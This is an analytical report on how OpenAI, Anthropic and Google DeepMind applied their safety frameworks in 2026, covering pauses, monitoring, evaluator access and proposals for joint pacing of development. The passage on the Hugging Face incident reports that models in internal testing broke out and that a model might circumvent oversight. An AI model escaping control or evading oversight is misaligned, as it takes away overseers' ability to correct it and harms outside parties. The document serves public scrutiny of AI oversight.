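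A fixed rule triggered the Astra slowdown, but ending it depended much more on the judgment of OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI rated the model Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient on the same day. Astra had refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and classifiers and monitoring were supposed to catch much of the rest. The framework doesn't specify how much must be caught.

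The Hugging Face incident fell within a real gap in OpenAI's framework. For models below Critical, the framework required safeguards only for release, and the models that broke out were in internal testing. None of them was rated Critical, since the first model to get that rating was Astra, which had no part in the incident.

But OpenAI had recognized the general danger earlier. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review of the company's first framework, discusses separate thresholds for deploying a model and for developing it further, so OpenAI had accepted since 2023 that a model might be too dangerous to keep training. In May 2026, two months before the incident, OpenAI wrote in its document for regulators that its risk process covered some internal uses, where a model might circumvent oversight. It had set the threshold for precautions during development too high and then underestimated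 a model that fell below it.

Better wording could not have fixed the second mistake, because a rule that depends on a company's estimate of a model's ability fails when the estimate is too low. The new monitoring rule partly avoids this by covering every model at or above a known level, whatever its test results. The company seems to have learned a burdensome and unwelcome lesson from experience.

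OpenAI has been slower to make the lesson binding. In its September guidelines, issued during its second pause, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. But by early December it had apparently still not published the rewritten Preparedness Framework, which would make these practices a public commitment.

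In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program OpenAI announced in November was much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the program's four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

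### Calls for joint pacing

Both companies have said that one developer can do little by slowing down alone. If they believe this, they should be pushing for rules that slow everyone, and in the autumn of 2026 they began to ask publicly for such rules.

Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported on OpenAI's appeal on September 9. Two days later Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, described a staff meeting at which Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. That month OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and backed four California bills, including bills on AI auditors and biological threats. In the October *Democratic governance* paper, OpenAI promised detailed proposals on pacing soon.

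On November 30, the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limiting how much more capable than people superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that the proposal has no first threshold yet and doesn't specify what evidence would satisfy it.

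Amodei's proposals go further in some respects. In his first essay on pacing, he asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of AI, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In the November essay, he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors without people), and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic's roadmap had promised a policy framework on pace by January 15, 2027, or an explanation of why it had decided against one. Amodei delivered an outline more than six weeks before that deadline.

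These proposals bring back much of the if-then structure that Anthropic removed from its own policy. A shared rule requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing a threshold resembles the 2023 design, except that it would bind every developer. If thresholds were too ambiguous for one company to follow, they would be no clearer in a statute or an industry agreement. The companies' support for shared limits therefore suggests that competition was a more important reason than ambiguity for abandoning individual ones. Anthropic could answer that ambiguity would do less damage under a regulator, which might act on an unclear warning because it has no business to lose to a rival.

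A company gives up little by supporting a joint limit before the limit has a number and a date. The companies' calls for a joint limit fit their stated belief in collective action, but a company that wanted to look responsible while continuing as before could also make them.

### Little to test at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind never named the lessons it said it had learned, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the company did next. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the company's procedure for a model that reaches an alert threshold, in which bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. An account of one real case, including the warning, the plan and any delay to a product, would make a comparison possible. Without such an account, the company's conduct is not evidence for or against its explanation.

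### How to read the pauses

The pauses are some evidence that developers can use their discretion to be cautious, since the published frameworks did not clearly require Anthropic's six-week delay or OpenAI's second pause. People who thought voluntary policies would never stop anything were too pessimistic. But the Astra slowdown followed from a rule written in advance, so the year's events don't show that discretion works better than commitments.

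Outside pressure explains part of the timing. Siddiqui links OpenAI's September talk of a joint pause to employee resignations, viral warnings from former researchers, and security disclosures. That month, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said that the shift toward safety would be worth its cost to maintain confidence in US companies. NPR notes that his promise about evaluators came after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field and Anthropic had announced a similar program. Anthropic also faced pressure in November, when METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for regulation.

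The September warnings can't explain what OpenAI did in July and August, although by then someone outside the company had been harmed and OpenAI had been publicly embarrassed. A company can learn from pressure as well as from accidents, but caution prompted by attention may fade when the attention does.

The hardest thing to judge is how much the pauses hurt the companies. OpenAI says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for lost revenue or time. It resumed its large run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. Astra was available by September 11, and demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power for existing ones. These facts suggest that the summer slowdown did no lasting damage to its business. Anthropic's training delay is longer, at six weeks,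 but still well short of the extended and painful pause that Mowshowitz said would prove him wrong.

OpenAI's monitoring is better evidence of learning than any of its pauses, because the company pays for it on every run it covers and did not do so before the incident. Anthropic's conduct in January will be better evidence than its announcement. Pretraining is due to begin just after the January 1 deadlines for automated attack investigations and central monitoring, both of which concern the security that the delay is supposed to improve. If either is unfinished, Anthropic will have to postpone pretraining again or begin before that security work is complete.
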